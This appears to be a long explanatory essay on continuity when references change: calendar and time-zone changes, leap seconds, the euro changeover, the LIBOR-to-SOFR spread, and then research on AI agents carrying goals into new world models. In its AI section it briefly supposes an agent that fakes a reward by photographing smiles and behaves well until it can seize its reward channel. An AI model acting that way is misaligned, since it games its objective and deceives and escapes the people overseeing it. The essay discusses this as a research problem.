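Many appointments still went wrong because Microsoft's Outlook saved single appointments in UTC. If someone in New York entered a 09:00 meeting for 15 March before updating their computer, Outlook saved it as 14:00 UTC and displayed it as 10:00 after the update. Microsoft issued tools that searched calendars for affected appointments and moved them an hour earlier. It also advised people to write the time of a meeting in the text of the invitation, so readers could check it against the time Outlook displayed.

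Moving every appointment by an hour would have been wrong too. Appointments entered after the update were already correct, so a repair had to account for which rules the computer was using when each entry was made. Some older entries were also correct. Suppose a London office had scheduled a call for 14:00 London time on 15 March, when Britain was still on winter time, and the New Yorker had entered it as 09:00. Outlook's new display of 10:00 was accurate, because London's clocks had not changed. Moving the call to 09:00 would have made the New Yorker join an hour early. A proper repair required knowing which place's local time each appointment followed, and a UTC time doesn't include that information.

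### Lebanon's two times

Lebanon's clocks were due to go forward on the night of 25 March 2023. On 23 March the caretaker prime minister, Najib Mikati, postponed the change to 20 April, which would let people observing Ramadan break their fast an hour earlier by the clock. The Maronite Church, several television stations and many schools and businesses changed their clocks on the original date anyway. For a few days the country kept two different times, divided largely along religious lines.

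On the day of the announcement, the volunteers published a new version of the time-zone database that included the postponement. Two days was far too little time for it to reach most devices. The mobile networks asked customers to switch off automatic time-setting, but the clocks on many phones went forward anyway. Middle East Airlines stayed on winter time and adjusted its flight times to fit international schedules. For example, a departure agreed with foreign airports for 07:00 UTC would have been 10:00 in Beirut under summer time and had to be changed to 09:00.

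On 27 March the cabinet gave in and set the change for the night of the 29th. The next day the volunteers released another version, which went back to the earlier data. The database therefore has Beirut changing its clocks on 26 March, when the Church did, rather than when the government did. This was practical because most devices had never received the postponement, but programs that use the database are now an hour off when they convert a government office's official time for 28 March 2023.

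"09:00, Asia/Beirut" was the right way to save a meeting for Monday 27 March, but people still couldn't tell from it when to arrive. A reference that updates when the rules change needs an institution whose definition people accept, and for those few days Lebanon had at least two candidates for that role.

A different problem arises when one time zone splits in two, as happened in Chile in 2025. The southern region of Aysén began staying on summer time all year, while Santiago kept changing its clocks. The database had used the name America/Santiago for both places, so the volunteers added a new one, America/Coyhaique, after Aysén's capital. Someone in Coyhaique who had already saved a July meeting as "09:00, America/Santiago" had followed the best advice available, but 09:00 in Santiago that day was 10:00 in Coyhaique. An update alone can't fix this, because the old name doesn't show which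 of the two places the meeting was in.

TC39 tries to limit the damage from such splits. Some versions of the database treat Oslo, Stockholm, Copenhagen and Berlin as one zone, but JavaScript systems generally keep separate zone names for different countries, so that a change in German law can't move appointments in Norway. This protects against splits between countries, but nobody can create separate names in advance for every region within a country that might later adopt its own time rules.

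### Two-digit years

Before 2000, many programs saved only the last two digits of a year, so they could misread 1 January 2000 as 1 January 1900. The thorough repair was to rewrite every record with a four-digit year. A cheaper repair left the records alone and used a pivot year to change how programs read them. With a pivot of 30, a program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999.

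The pivot works as long as every year in the records falls within the same hundred-year span. A thirty-year mortgage signed in 2005 ends in 2035, which the program reads as 1935, so the loan appears to end seventy years before it began. The program also reads a birth year of 1928 as 2028.

Some programs interpret two-digit years using a pivot that moves with the current date. Java's traditional date reader, for example, picks the year that falls between 80 years before the present and 20 years after it. This postpones the problem for new records, but the digits in old records can change meaning over time, which wouldn't happen with a fixed pivot. A birth year stored as 47 is read as 1947 in 2026 and as 2047 in 2028.

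### The end of the leap second

UTC itself is about to change. It runs at the rate of atomic clocks, but the Earth's rotation is slightly irregular, so timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds since 1972 to keep the two within 0.9 seconds of each other. A leap second has the label 23:59:60, which much software can't represent. Desruisseaux says programs that don't support leap seconds should treat second 60 as second 59, and Temporal normally does the same.

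Even the "accurate" 72 hours in iCalendar can be off by a second, because the standard forbids programs to count leap seconds when they work out a duration. If a leap second is added during that period, it lasts 259,201 seconds instead of 259,200. This hardly matters to a customer cancelling an order, but it matters to computers that have to agree on the sequence of events. In 2012 a leap second brought down Reddit and disrupted the booking system of the airline Qantas (许, 2026, *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*). Google and some other companies have since spread the extra second over many hours so that no clock shows an odd time, but their clocks disagree slightly with everyone else's during those hours.

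In 2022 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the body of member states that governs international units, decided to let UTC differ more from time measured by the Earth's rotation. Its *Resolution 4*, published by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), would increase the permitted difference "in, or before, 2035" and asks for a new limit that would last at least a century.

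The Conference settled the details at Versailles on 15 October 2026. The new limit is 3,600 seconds, or one hour, and applies from 20 May 2027, according to *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, a Xinhua report by 罗 (2026). At the average rate since 1972, about half a second a year, the difference would take about 7,200 years to reach an hour. The Earth's rotation is slowing over the long run, so the limit will probably be reached sooner, but still not for centuries. The headline of *It's Official*, a report by Bassi (2026) in *Smithsonian* magazine, used the term "leap hour" for the result.

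The hurry arose because the Earth has lately been spinning faster, and timekeepers might have had to remove a second for the first time, which nobody had tested. A negative leap second would skip 23:59:59, much as the Act of 1750 skipped 3 September, and anything scheduled for that second would have no time to happen. 许 reports that experts put the chance at 30 per cent by 2035. BIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting*, the minutes of a committee that prepared the vote, records that most member states' representatives wanted the change "as fast as possible" because of this risk.

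The same minutes describe the one-hour limit as no problem for most countries, and mention short-term solutions for some of the systems that can tolerate only a smaller difference. For example, a telescope controller might use UTC to work out which way the Earth is facing. The Earth turns through 15 seconds of arc in each second of time, so the controller's aim will slowly drift off target as the difference grows. It won't produce an error message, because every UTC time it receives will still be valid.

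A similar question arises for laws, on a much longer timescale. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, notes that UTC is the legal basis for timekeeping in many countries, and these will follow the new definition automatically. In Britain, however, under the Interpretation Act 1978, times in Acts of Parliament mean Greenwich mean time, traditionally based on the Earth's rotation, unless the Act in question specifies otherwise. While leap seconds kept Greenwich mean time within a second of UTC, hardly anyone had a reason to ask which of the two a statute meant.

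## Replacing a currency or an interest rate that contracts refer to

Lawmakers passed similar rules to keep existing contracts in force when Bulgaria replaced the lev with the euro on 1 January 2026 and when banks stopped supplying the figures for LIBOR, an interest rate named in contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Anyone could work out what a debt in leva came to in euros. But no other rate measured quite the same thing as LIBOR, so a lender who received the replacement rate could end up with more or less money than under LIBOR.

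### The euro

The main rule is Article 3 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1103/97* (1997), adopted before the euro existed. Under it, introducing the euro does not alter any term of a contract, excuse anyone from performing it, or let one side end it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Without such a rule, a borrower paying a fixed rate of 9 per cent when new loans cost 5 per cent might have argued that the debt ended when its currency was abolished. The argument would probably have failed anyway. A 1996 draft in the Council's records already calls the continuity of contracts "a generally accepted principle of law".

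Article 4 covers the arithmetic. Each conversion rate gives the value of one euro in the old currency to six significant figures, and nobody may shorten it. For Bulgaria, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1409* (2025) set the rate at 1.95583 leva. A monthly loan payment of 1,000 leva therefore becomes

1,000 / 1.95583 = 511.2919,

which Article 5 rounds to the nearest cent, €511.29.

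People converting leva to euros must divide by the official rate, not multiply by its inverse. Rounded to six figures, the inverse is 0.511292, which turns a million leva into €511,292.00. Dividing gives €511,291.88. The 12-cent difference is small, but two banks using different methods would calculate slightly different amounts for what they owed each other.

Bulgarian law applies the same principles to everything from loans to share capital. The bank Fibank told customers that it would convert their loans and deposits automatically, with no new agreement to sign. According to the law firm Ruskov Law, lenders could not use the changeover to raise the rate on a variable-rate loan.

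### Where rounding moves money

The conversion from leva to euros is exact until someone rounds it. A cent is worth nearly two stotinki (hundredths of a lev), so different sums in leva can round to the same sum in euros. Both 99 stotinki and 1 lev become €0.51, and nobody can tell from that figure which one the original debt was.

The result can also depend on whether people convert each payment or the total. The borrower who owes 1,000 leva a month for twenty years will pay 240 × €511.29 = €122,709.60. Converting the total of 240,000 leva instead gives €122,710.05, which is 45 cents more. The official guidance for accountants, evroto.bg's *Instructions on the implementation of Chapter Four, Section II 'Accounting Documents'*, has examples with larger differences.

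| Item | Converted as a total | Converted piece by piece | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 units of material at 16 leva | €899.87 | €899.80 | −€0.07 |
| 2,350 goods at 610 leva | €732,936.91 | €732,941.50 | +€4.59 |
| 5,000 shares of 10 leva | €25,564.59 | €25,550.00 | −€14.59 |
| 500 shares of 100 leva | €25,564.59 | €25,565.00 | +€0.41 |

The last two rows describe companies with the same capital of 50,000 leva, divided into shares of different sizes. The first company moves the missing €14.59 from share capital to retained earnings, so its shareholders still own it.

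Bulgaria's lawmakers decided who should benefit from some of these fractions. Employers must round wages up, so unpaid wages of 1,024.51 leva, or €523.8236, become €523.83 rather than €523.82. Ruskov Law adds that payroll staff round each part of the wage and each deduction separately, so a worker with several deductions can lose some of that gain. A tax debt of one stotinka is slightly more than half a cent, so the ordinary rule would nearly double it by rounding it up to a whole cent. The state wrote off such debts instead.

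The 1997 regulation also covered contracts that used the ECU, a unit from before the euro whose value came from a basket of European currencies. Article 2 replaced each ECU with one euro. This didn't change the value of a claim on the day of conversion, but the value could rise or fall differently afterwards. The basket had included the British pound, and Britain didn't adopt the euro, so from 1999 the claim no longer followed the pound even in part.

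### What LIBOR measured

The English judgment *Standard Chartered PLC v Guaranty Nominees Ltd & Ors* (Flaux and Foxton, 2024) traces LIBOR, the London interbank offered rate, to a 1969 loan to the Shah of Iran on which the interest followed the lending banks' own borrowing costs. LIBOR later became a published rate, with separate figures for different currencies and lengths of loan. From 1998, its administrators asked each bank on a panel what rate it could borrow at from other banks just before 11 a.m. If fifteen banks replied, the administrators dropped the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the other seven.

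The answers were estimates, and some banks misreported theirs to look healthier or to profit from contracts linked to the rate. Fines and a change of administrator partly dealt with the cheating, but banks were also making far fewer unsecured loans to each other after the financial crisis. By 2017 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA, doubted that the rate could last without an active market to base it on. The banks agreed to keep answering until the end of 2021, and this was later extended to June 2023 for the main dollar rates.

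The US Congress put the value of contracts that referred to LIBOR at more than $200 trillion, and the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024) mentions an estimate of $400 trillion.

In 2014 the Federal Reserve set up a committee to find a replacement for dollar LIBOR. The committee rejected other unsecured rates because they depended on the same thin market. It also rejected the rate on US Treasury bills, which tends to fall in a crisis, when investors want safe assets and private borrowers have to pay more. In 2017 it chose the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which is calculated from a very large number of actual loans.

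The loans that SOFR is based on last one night, and the lender holds US government bonds as security. Someone who lends to a bank for three months without security also wants to be paid for the risk that the bank will fail. SOFR does not include that payment, as LIBOR did. A version called Term SOFR deals with the difference in length by using futures prices to estimate the overnight rate over the coming three months, but it still leaves out nearly all of the payment for credit risk.

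### Deriving the spread

The replacement rate includes a fixed addition to make up for the difference between it and the old rate. ICMA's *Adjustment spread for use in certain LIBOR bond fallbacks* (2020) describes the addition as a way to keep a bond's original economics by reflecting the banks' credit risk. ISDA, the trade body for derivatives, asked market participants how to calculate the addition, and most respondents chose a five-year median.

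The calculation is in Bloomberg's *IBOR Fallback Rate Adjustments Rule Book* (2025). For three-month LIBOR, it takes each business day *t* in a five-year period and works out

gap on day *t* = LIBOR on day *t* − SOFR compounded over the three months from about day *t*.

The spread is the median of these gaps. ISDA (2021) announced that the spreads became fixed on 5 March 2021, when the FCA gave the dates on which LIBOR would end. Calculating each gap takes three months of later overnight rates, so the five years ran from about December 2015 to December 2020. The New York Fed has published SOFR only since April 2018, so the earlier gaps must have been calculated from its reconstructed figures. The resulting spread was 0.26161 percentage points.

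A short crisis has little effect on a median. Suppose the gaps on five days are 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.35 and 1.40 points. The median is 0.26, while the 1.40 gap raises the mean to 0.47. The American committee found that a median would generally have followed LIBOR more closely than a mean would. It also considered a spread that moved with market conditions, but calculating one would have required data from the unsecured market, where trading had become too thin to support LIBOR.

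### One loan payment

A $1,000,000 loan might charge interest for 91 days at three-month LIBOR plus 2 percentage points, using the 360-day year customary for such loans. Bloomberg Law's *Libor Rates Set for Last Time, Closing Books on Five-Decade Run* (2023) gives the last rate from the bank panel, on 30 June 2023, as 5.54543 per cent. That was 0.266 percentage points above the rate on overnight index swaps, which reflects the overnight rate that traders expect. The swap rate was therefore 5.27943 per cent, a reasonable stand-in for Term SOFR that day.

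| Basis for the payment | Rate including the 2 points | Interest for 91 days |
|---|---|---|
| LIBOR | 7.54543% | $19,073.17 |
| Stand-in for Term SOFR, no spread | 7.27943% | $18,400.78 |
| Stand-in for Term SOFR plus 0.26161 | 7.54104% | $19,062.07 |

Without the spread the lender would lose $672.39 a quarter, and with it the loss is only $11.10. (In practice, as the loan-market association LSTA explains, a loan ran to the end of its current LIBOR period and switched at the next rate-setting.)

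The match is this close because June 2023 was an ordinary month for those five years. If a banking scare had pushed the gap up to 1.26161 points, the lender would have received about $2,528 less for the quarter under the replacement than under LIBOR. In a very calm period with a gap of 0.10 points, the borrower would have paid about $408 more under the replacement.

### The LIBOR Act and synthetic LIBOR

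Many contracts covered a gap of a day or two in LIBOR's publication but not its permanent end. Some required the parties to use the last published figure, which would have turned a floating rate into a fixed one. If market rates had then fallen to 3 per cent, the borrower in the example would have overpaid by more than $25,000 a year.

In March 2022, Congress passed a law for LIBOR contracts governed by American law. The Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR)*, cancels any fallback that relies on an old LIBOR figure or requires someone to poll banks for quotes. If the contract then names neither another rate nor a person to choose one, or if the person with the power to choose doesn't do so in time, a rate selected by the Federal Reserve replaces LIBOR. Contracts that name a fallback rate unrelated to LIBOR keep it, and parties can opt out in writing.

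Congress wrote the spreads into the statute, from 0.00644 percentage points for overnight LIBOR to 0.71513 for the twelve-month rate. The Federal Reserve's *Regulations Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2023) set the replacement rates to which they are added. Consumer loans moved gradually to the fixed spread over a year, starting from the gap between LIBOR and the replacement rate on LIBOR's last day. If that gap had been 0.10 points for a loan tied to three-month LIBOR, the household would have paid a spread of about 0.18 after six months and the full 0.26161 after twelve.

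Like Article 3 of the euro regulation, the Act prevents anyone from using the change to escape a contract. Under the U.S. Code's *Continuity of contract and safe harbor*, the new rate also counts as a "commercially substantial equivalent" of LIBOR, and nobody may treat it as affecting "the amount or timing" of a payment. This is a legal fiction, since the lender in the example receives $11.10 less, whereas a similar statement about the euro would be true to within a cent. Congress adopted the fiction to stop lawsuits over such differences, and the lender can't sue for the $11.10.

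Britain's FCA ordered LIBOR's administrator to keep publishing some of the rates under the same name, but calculated by formula, after the bank panels closed. The "synthetic" dollar LIBOR, published from July 2023 to 30 September 2024, was Term SOFR plus the same fixed spread. Contracts that referred simply to LIBOR, and computers that read the rate from a screen, could carry on as before. The FCA said the new rate did not represent the market LIBOR had been meant to measure, but considered it a fair approximation of what the old rate would have been.

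Synthetic LIBOR gave people another fifteen months to amend their dollar contracts, which they could do only if enough of the other side agreed.

### Standard Chartered's shares

In 2006 the bank Standard Chartered raised $750 million by selling preference shares with no end date at $100,000 each. The shares paid dividends of 6.409 per cent a year until January 2017, and three-month dollar LIBOR plus 1.51 percentage points from then on. In January 2023 the bank asked investors to accept a rate based on SOFR instead, but the proposal failed because it needed 75 per cent of the votes cast and got only 67.

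The terms of the shares defined LIBOR as a figure on a particular screen page and gave three fallbacks. The bank was to ask four large banks in London for quotes, then three in New York, and if both attempts failed, it was to use "three month US dollar LIBOR in effect" two business days before the dividend period. Banks no longer gave such quotes. The American Act didn't help because English law governed the shares. Synthetic LIBOR ended on the second day of the hearing.

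Standard Chartered argued that "LIBOR in effect" could mean a rate that was effectively LIBOR. Flaux and Foxton rejected this because the words naturally meant a LIBOR rate still in force on that day, and because the drafters were unlikely to have put such a broad power last, after two narrow procedures for doing the same job. The express terms therefore provided no rate.

Some investment funds that held the shares wanted the court to fill the gap by requiring the bank to buy the shares back at the full $100,000. The judges called this "wholly untenable". The terms of issue gave investors no right to demand their money back. If the terms had required the bank to redeem the shares, regulators would not have counted them as its safest class of capital when it sold them.

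The court instead implied a term that dividends should follow "the reasonable alternative rate" to LIBOR at the date of each calculation. Its main reason was that LIBOR was "a means to an end, not Holy Writ in itself". The parties wanted dividends that moved with the cost of borrowing, and the published figure was machinery for measuring that cost. Under earlier cases, courts could replace such machinery when it failed if the underlying obligation could survive without it. The three fallbacks also suggested that the parties would accept a somewhat different rate to keep the dividends being paid.

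The judges found support in a shipping case from 2021. The hire for a ship of almost 180,000 tonnes depended on an index for ships of 172,000 tonnes, plus 4 per cent for the difference in size. The index then changed to ships of 180,000 tonnes. Adding the 4 per cent to the new index would have counted the extra size twice, so the judge implied a reasonable adjustment in place of the 4 per cent.

They also found an opinion that Leonard Hoffmann, later the Lord Hoffmann of the *Mannai* case, wrote for the Law Society in 1981, after the Bank of England abolished its Minimum Lending Rate. He thought a court would look for the nearest equivalent rate "rather than accept the consequences of declaring itself defeated".

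Standard Chartered had asked for a power to use a reasonable rate. The court made the test objective, so a judge, not the bank, ultimately decides what is reasonable. It also allowed for the reasonable rate to change, for example if a large unsecured market between banks returned. At the time of the ruling, the rate was Term SOFR plus 0.26161 percentage points, which both sides' experts accepted as the closest available rate.

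### Who gains and who loses

The funds' barrister, Lord Wolfson, objected that neither side would have agreed to risk a rate materially higher or lower than LIBOR. The experts confirmed this risk, agreeing that a fixed spread pays too little in times of stress and too much in calm ones. An investor might particularly value the extra income LIBOR would have paid in a crisis, when other investments do badly. So might a bank that lends at Term SOFR but borrows without security, because its own costs rise just when the spread fails to cover them.

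Faten Sabry, for Standard Chartered, and Albert Metz, for the funds, disagreed about the overall effect. Sabry calculated that the replacement would have been above LIBOR 83.9 per cent of the time between 1998 and 2023, using a spread recalculated from the previous five years. Metz, using Treasury rates as a substitute for SOFR, found LIBOR higher 68.1 per cent of the time between 1986 and 2019. Neither percentage shows who would have received more money, because LIBOR could be slightly lower in most quarters and much higher in a few. Metz also estimated that dividends over the life of the shares would have been 4.6 per cent lower under the replacement. With a different substitute for SOFR, Sabry got 3.37 per cent, and found no difference on the dates when floating dividends were actually due.

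Even on Metz's figure, the replacement costs investors much less than having no rate would. At the last panel rate, one share paid 7.05543 per cent, or about $7,055 a year, so a 4.6 per cent loss is $325. If the dividend clause had failed, the investor would have lost all $7,055. Hoffmann had pointed out that in an ordinary loan, the failure of the interest clause could end the contract and make the whole debt repayable at once. Redeeming the preference shares would have required $750 million.

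This is a strong argument for having some replacement, but it doesn't show that 0.26161 is the right spread. A slightly higher spread would also have kept the contracts in force, while favouring lenders. A better defence is that market participants chose the method in open consultations, before anyone knew who would gain from it in later years. Flaux and Foxton added that the price of Standard Chartered's shares hadn't moved when the bank announced its proposal in 2022, though they gave this little weight.

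Later events can't settle the disagreement between the experts either, because LIBOR was calculated from rates that banks submitted, and nobody has asked banks for those rates since 30 June 2023. The old British calendar followed fixed rules, so anyone can still work out what a date would have been under it.

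## Formal methods for carrying a goal into a new world model

When LIBOR ended, judges and lawmakers could ask experts which available rate came closest to it. An artificial agent that replaces its world model also has to find the closest match for whatever its goal mentions, but it may have no one to ask. De Blanc's 2011 paper gives a procedure for very simple agents. Later authors mostly questioned its assumptions, especially that programmers can read the new model and that a good match exists.

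### De Blanc's translation map

De Blanc works with finite-state models. At each time step the agent takes one of a fixed set of actions, the world enters one of a finite number of hidden states, and the agent receives one of a fixed set of sensor readings. The next state depends, with some randomness, on the current state and the action, while the reading depends only on the state. A new model has different hidden states and different rules connecting them, but the agent's actions and sensors stay the same.

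Two kinds of matrix describe such a model completely. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, with one row and one column for every state. Column j gives the probabilities of the next state when the agent takes action x in state j. A single output matrix A, with a row for each sensor reading and a column for each state, gives the probability of each reading in each state.

The programmers wrote a utility function U for the states of the old model, O₀, and the agent now prefers a new model, O₁. Given a translation map φ from the new states to the old ones, the new utility function is U∘φ, which means "first φ, then U". The map is stochastic: it turns a new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of new state j is therefore an average,

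U′(j) = Σᵢ U(i) φᵢⱼ,

where φᵢⱼ is the probability that new state j corresponds to old state i.

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models have identical structures, φ should match each state with its counterpart. If the structures are nearly identical, φ should come close to such a matching. The last requirement matters most in practice, because an agent has no reason to replace a model with an identical one, but two decent models of the same world ought to resemble each other.

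To measure the resemblance, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, though it need not be a true inverse of φ. With both maps, either model can simulate the other. To predict the effect of action x in the new model, the agent translates its current state into the old model, applies the old transition matrix and translates the result back. The combined operation, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should be close to T₁ˣ. Sensor readings mean the same in both models, so they don't need to be translated back, and A₀φ should be close to A₁.

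The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where p is the true distribution and q an approximation to it. It is zero when the two are the same, grows as q gives less probability to things that p makes likely, and is infinite if q rules out something that p allows. For a pair of matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns, treating each model's own matrix as the truth. He then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise the total

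Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the matrices the wrong size to multiply. De Blanc's explanation in words compares A₀φ with A₁, as here.)

### The corridor

De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The matrix for moving right and the output matrix are

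```
        0 0 0 0               1 0 0 0
T₀ᴿ =   1 0 0 0        A₀ =   0 1 1 0
        0 1 0 0               0 0 0 1
        0 0 1 1
```

The third column of T₀ᴿ has its 1 in the fourth row because moving right from the third location leads to the fourth. The middle row of A₀ has two 1s because the two inner locations look alike.

The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc thinks the agent should clearly stand at the right end, though he allows that someone might make a strained argument for one step short of it because the corridor is longer than expected. His program found φ by hill climbing, which starts from random values and makes small changes as long as they improve the total. Ten runs ended at several different solutions, and the best gave this φ.

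| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new end locations match the old ones, and the new middle location counts as about half of each old inner location. The goal stays at the right end.

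φ maps the ends so well because of the sensors. Only old location 4 produces the reading "right end", so if φ sent new location 5 anywhere else, the old model would assign zero probability to a reading that the agent gets there, and the divergence would be infinite.

The translation is much rougher in the middle. In the new model, moving right from location 2 takes the agent to location 3. In the translation through the old model, φ maps new location 2 to old location 2, the move leads to old location 3, and φ⁻¹ maps that to new location 4 with probability 0.715 and to new location 3 with probability 0.283. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds at the ends, but the new middle location comes back as itself with probability 0.276, lower than the probability for either neighbour.

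So the right end was an easy goal to translate. If the programmers had wanted the agent at the third of the four locations, U∘φ would be 1 at new location 4 and 0.496 at the middle one, and the agent would go to location 4. The third location in the old corridor was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, but in the new corridor those are different places. φ gives more weight to the second description because that produces a better overall fit between the models. The calculation doesn't include the programmers' reasons for choosing that spot.

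De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for finite-state models, and large ones need too much computation. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents that get new sensors or motors. He also questions his own sharp distinction between not knowing which model is right and not knowing which state the world is in. Programmers might instead specify one large model with utilities for only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest.

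Readers raised further doubts in the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One thought that changing ontologies involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc chose the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which depends on which of the two distributions is treated as the true one. The total includes both directions and stays the same if the two models and their maps swap places, which reduces this concern. But another measure might produce a different φ, and the paper gives no reason for preferring this one.

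U∘φ can also be too coarse. Suppose an agent on a line of ten positions wants to be as far right as possible, then finds that each position consists of ten smaller ones. If φ assigns every small position to the large one that contains it, the last ten are equally good and the agent has no reason to go on to the end. A stochastic map can reduce this problem. If the corridor agent had valued its four locations at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3, so no two would be equally good.

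### Keeping the old model

Perhaps the agent doesn't need to translate its goal. It could build any new models to make predictions and keep using its original model to decide what it values. People may do something similar, since a physicist cares about friends as people and not as quantum fields.

Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how this could go wrong in the Arbital article *Ontology identification*. To leave aside the vagueness of human values, he imagines an agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make diamond. Diamond consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The agent's programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. They restrict the agent to hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms, represent carbon atoms as type-6 objects, and define its utility function as the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others.

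The agent then observes the results of quantum experiments, which no simple universe of classical atoms would produce. Its best remaining hypothesis is a universe containing a giant computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in that imagined outer universe, and what it would do in ours is far from clear. Yudkowsky adds that it would behave exactly the same way if it believed in quarks but considered every universe made of them equally good.

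That is a strong objection to an agent that can think only in its old model. An agent that predicts with the new model and evaluates with the old one would not have to invent the giant computer, but it would have to restate each prediction in the old terms before evaluating it. φ does this restating, so this version of the proposal still needs a translation.

### Finding diamond inside a computer program

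De Blanc's programmers can write out both models as small matrices, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers models that an agent has found for itself. His paper *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its surroundings. AIXI gives a program that takes n bits to specify an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and discards any program that contradicts its observations.

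Such an agent predicts extremely well, but nobody could easily tell it to make diamond. People know what a program's outputs mean because those outputs have to match the agent's camera readings. Internally, however, the program might represent carbon atoms in any way, or only as a by-product of simulating something else.

Hutter's agent avoids the difficulty by maximising a reward that it observes. Soares rejects this approach for the same reason de Blanc does. A capable agent rewarded for seeing smiling faces on video would probably just put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. Soares thinks that having people hand out the rewards would not help for long, because the agent could behave well until it found a way to take over the reward channel.

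Soares therefore wants a way to inspect any model the agent might adopt and rate it by the goal. He thinks an accurate model of our world must contain something roughly corresponding to atoms, but that the correspondence might be "convoluted and full of edge cases". He offers no method for finding this correspondence, calls de Blanc's paper preliminary and considers the problem open.

As a partial solution, Yudkowsky suggests allowing only models in a language that people can read, such as one built from objects, causes and categories. The programmers could then describe carbon by its structure, as six parts of one kind near six each of two other kinds, and diamond as carbon bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The agent would search its model for things that fit these descriptions, and search again each time the model changed. This could fail because the most natural model in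 the readable language might be a simulation of another program that nobody can read.

A successful search may also turn up cases that the old goal never covered. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. Whether it belongs in a diamond depends on why anyone wanted diamond, which physics cannot determine. Yudkowsky compares this to asking how much people should care about chimpanzees, whose brains have some but not all of the parts that seem to matter in a person. The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first need to find them in the new world model, and if its goal describes programmers as made of carbon atoms, it has the same problem again.

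Pärnpuu objects to treating all this as one problem with one solution, because a more detailed model of the same thing needs a different remedy from a change in social context. A third case is a goal whose object doesn't exist, such as finding one's sister when one has no sister. Pärnpuu also noted in 2016 that programmers had so far avoided the problem by intervening themselves, which was easier than building an agent that could handle it alone. Intervening works only while programmers can follow the changes in the agent's model. Yudkowsky expects trouble well before an agent discovers new physics, because merely finding a more efficient way to represent diamond could cause it.

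### Rescuing a utility function

Yudkowsky also asks how an agent should treat its old values when they turn out to rest on a wrong picture of the world. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm. Physicists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks these people should go on valuing warmth, which they now know to be moving particles, rather than conclude that warmth was an illusion and nothing in the universe is worth wanting. People likewise still value socks after learning that they are made of threads. His default rule is that when X turns out to consist of Y, an agent should feel about Y as it felt about X.

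Applying the default takes more judgement when one valued thing turns out to be two. For example, people who had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fire as the same thing would have to decide whether to keep valuing both.

They might also have built a theory on a mistake. Suppose they had believed that warmth was a fluid called caloric and had come to think the fluid was what mattered. If they looked for the closest thing to caloric in the new physics, they might end up valuing electricity. Yudkowsky would have them return to the point before the mistake and start again from their feelings about warmth. De Blanc's method can't do this because it starts from U and includes no record of how the programmers arrived at it.

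Going back has risks too. Many people came to believe in equal rights partly because they believed God created all souls equal. An adviser who discarded every moral view with a factual mistake in its history might discard some of the best ones. Yudkowsky lists several possible rules for deciding which theories to keep but does not choose among them.

One commenter on the article objects that the experience of heat is more basic than physicists' theories, because it never changes and the theories do. This would be a good answer for someone who wanted only the experience, but the people in the example want the outside world to be warm, including the parts they will never touch.

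Yudkowsky concedes that consistency alone does not favour rescuing any value. An agent that stops caring about warmth is as coherent as one that values moving particles. The case for rescue is addressed to people who are still confused and would rather not end up caring about nothing. It may well persuade a person, but an artificial agent with only a formula for its values has no earlier feelings to consult, so its designers would have to decide on the rescue for it.

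### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, looked for a way to detect that a goal has become ambiguous. In a post written with Rebecca Gorman, he calls it "model splintering" when concepts that are valid in one world model break down in the move to another. A goal that relied on those concepts then undergoes "value splintering".

In Armstrong's formal version, a model has a set of features, a set of environments that it covers, and probabilities linking the features. A refined model covers at least the same environments and is better in some respect, such as accuracy. A map q takes new environments back to the old ones they correspond to, much as de Blanc's φ does for states. If R was the old reward function, a new one R\* is faithful to it as long as

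R\*(e) = R(q(e))

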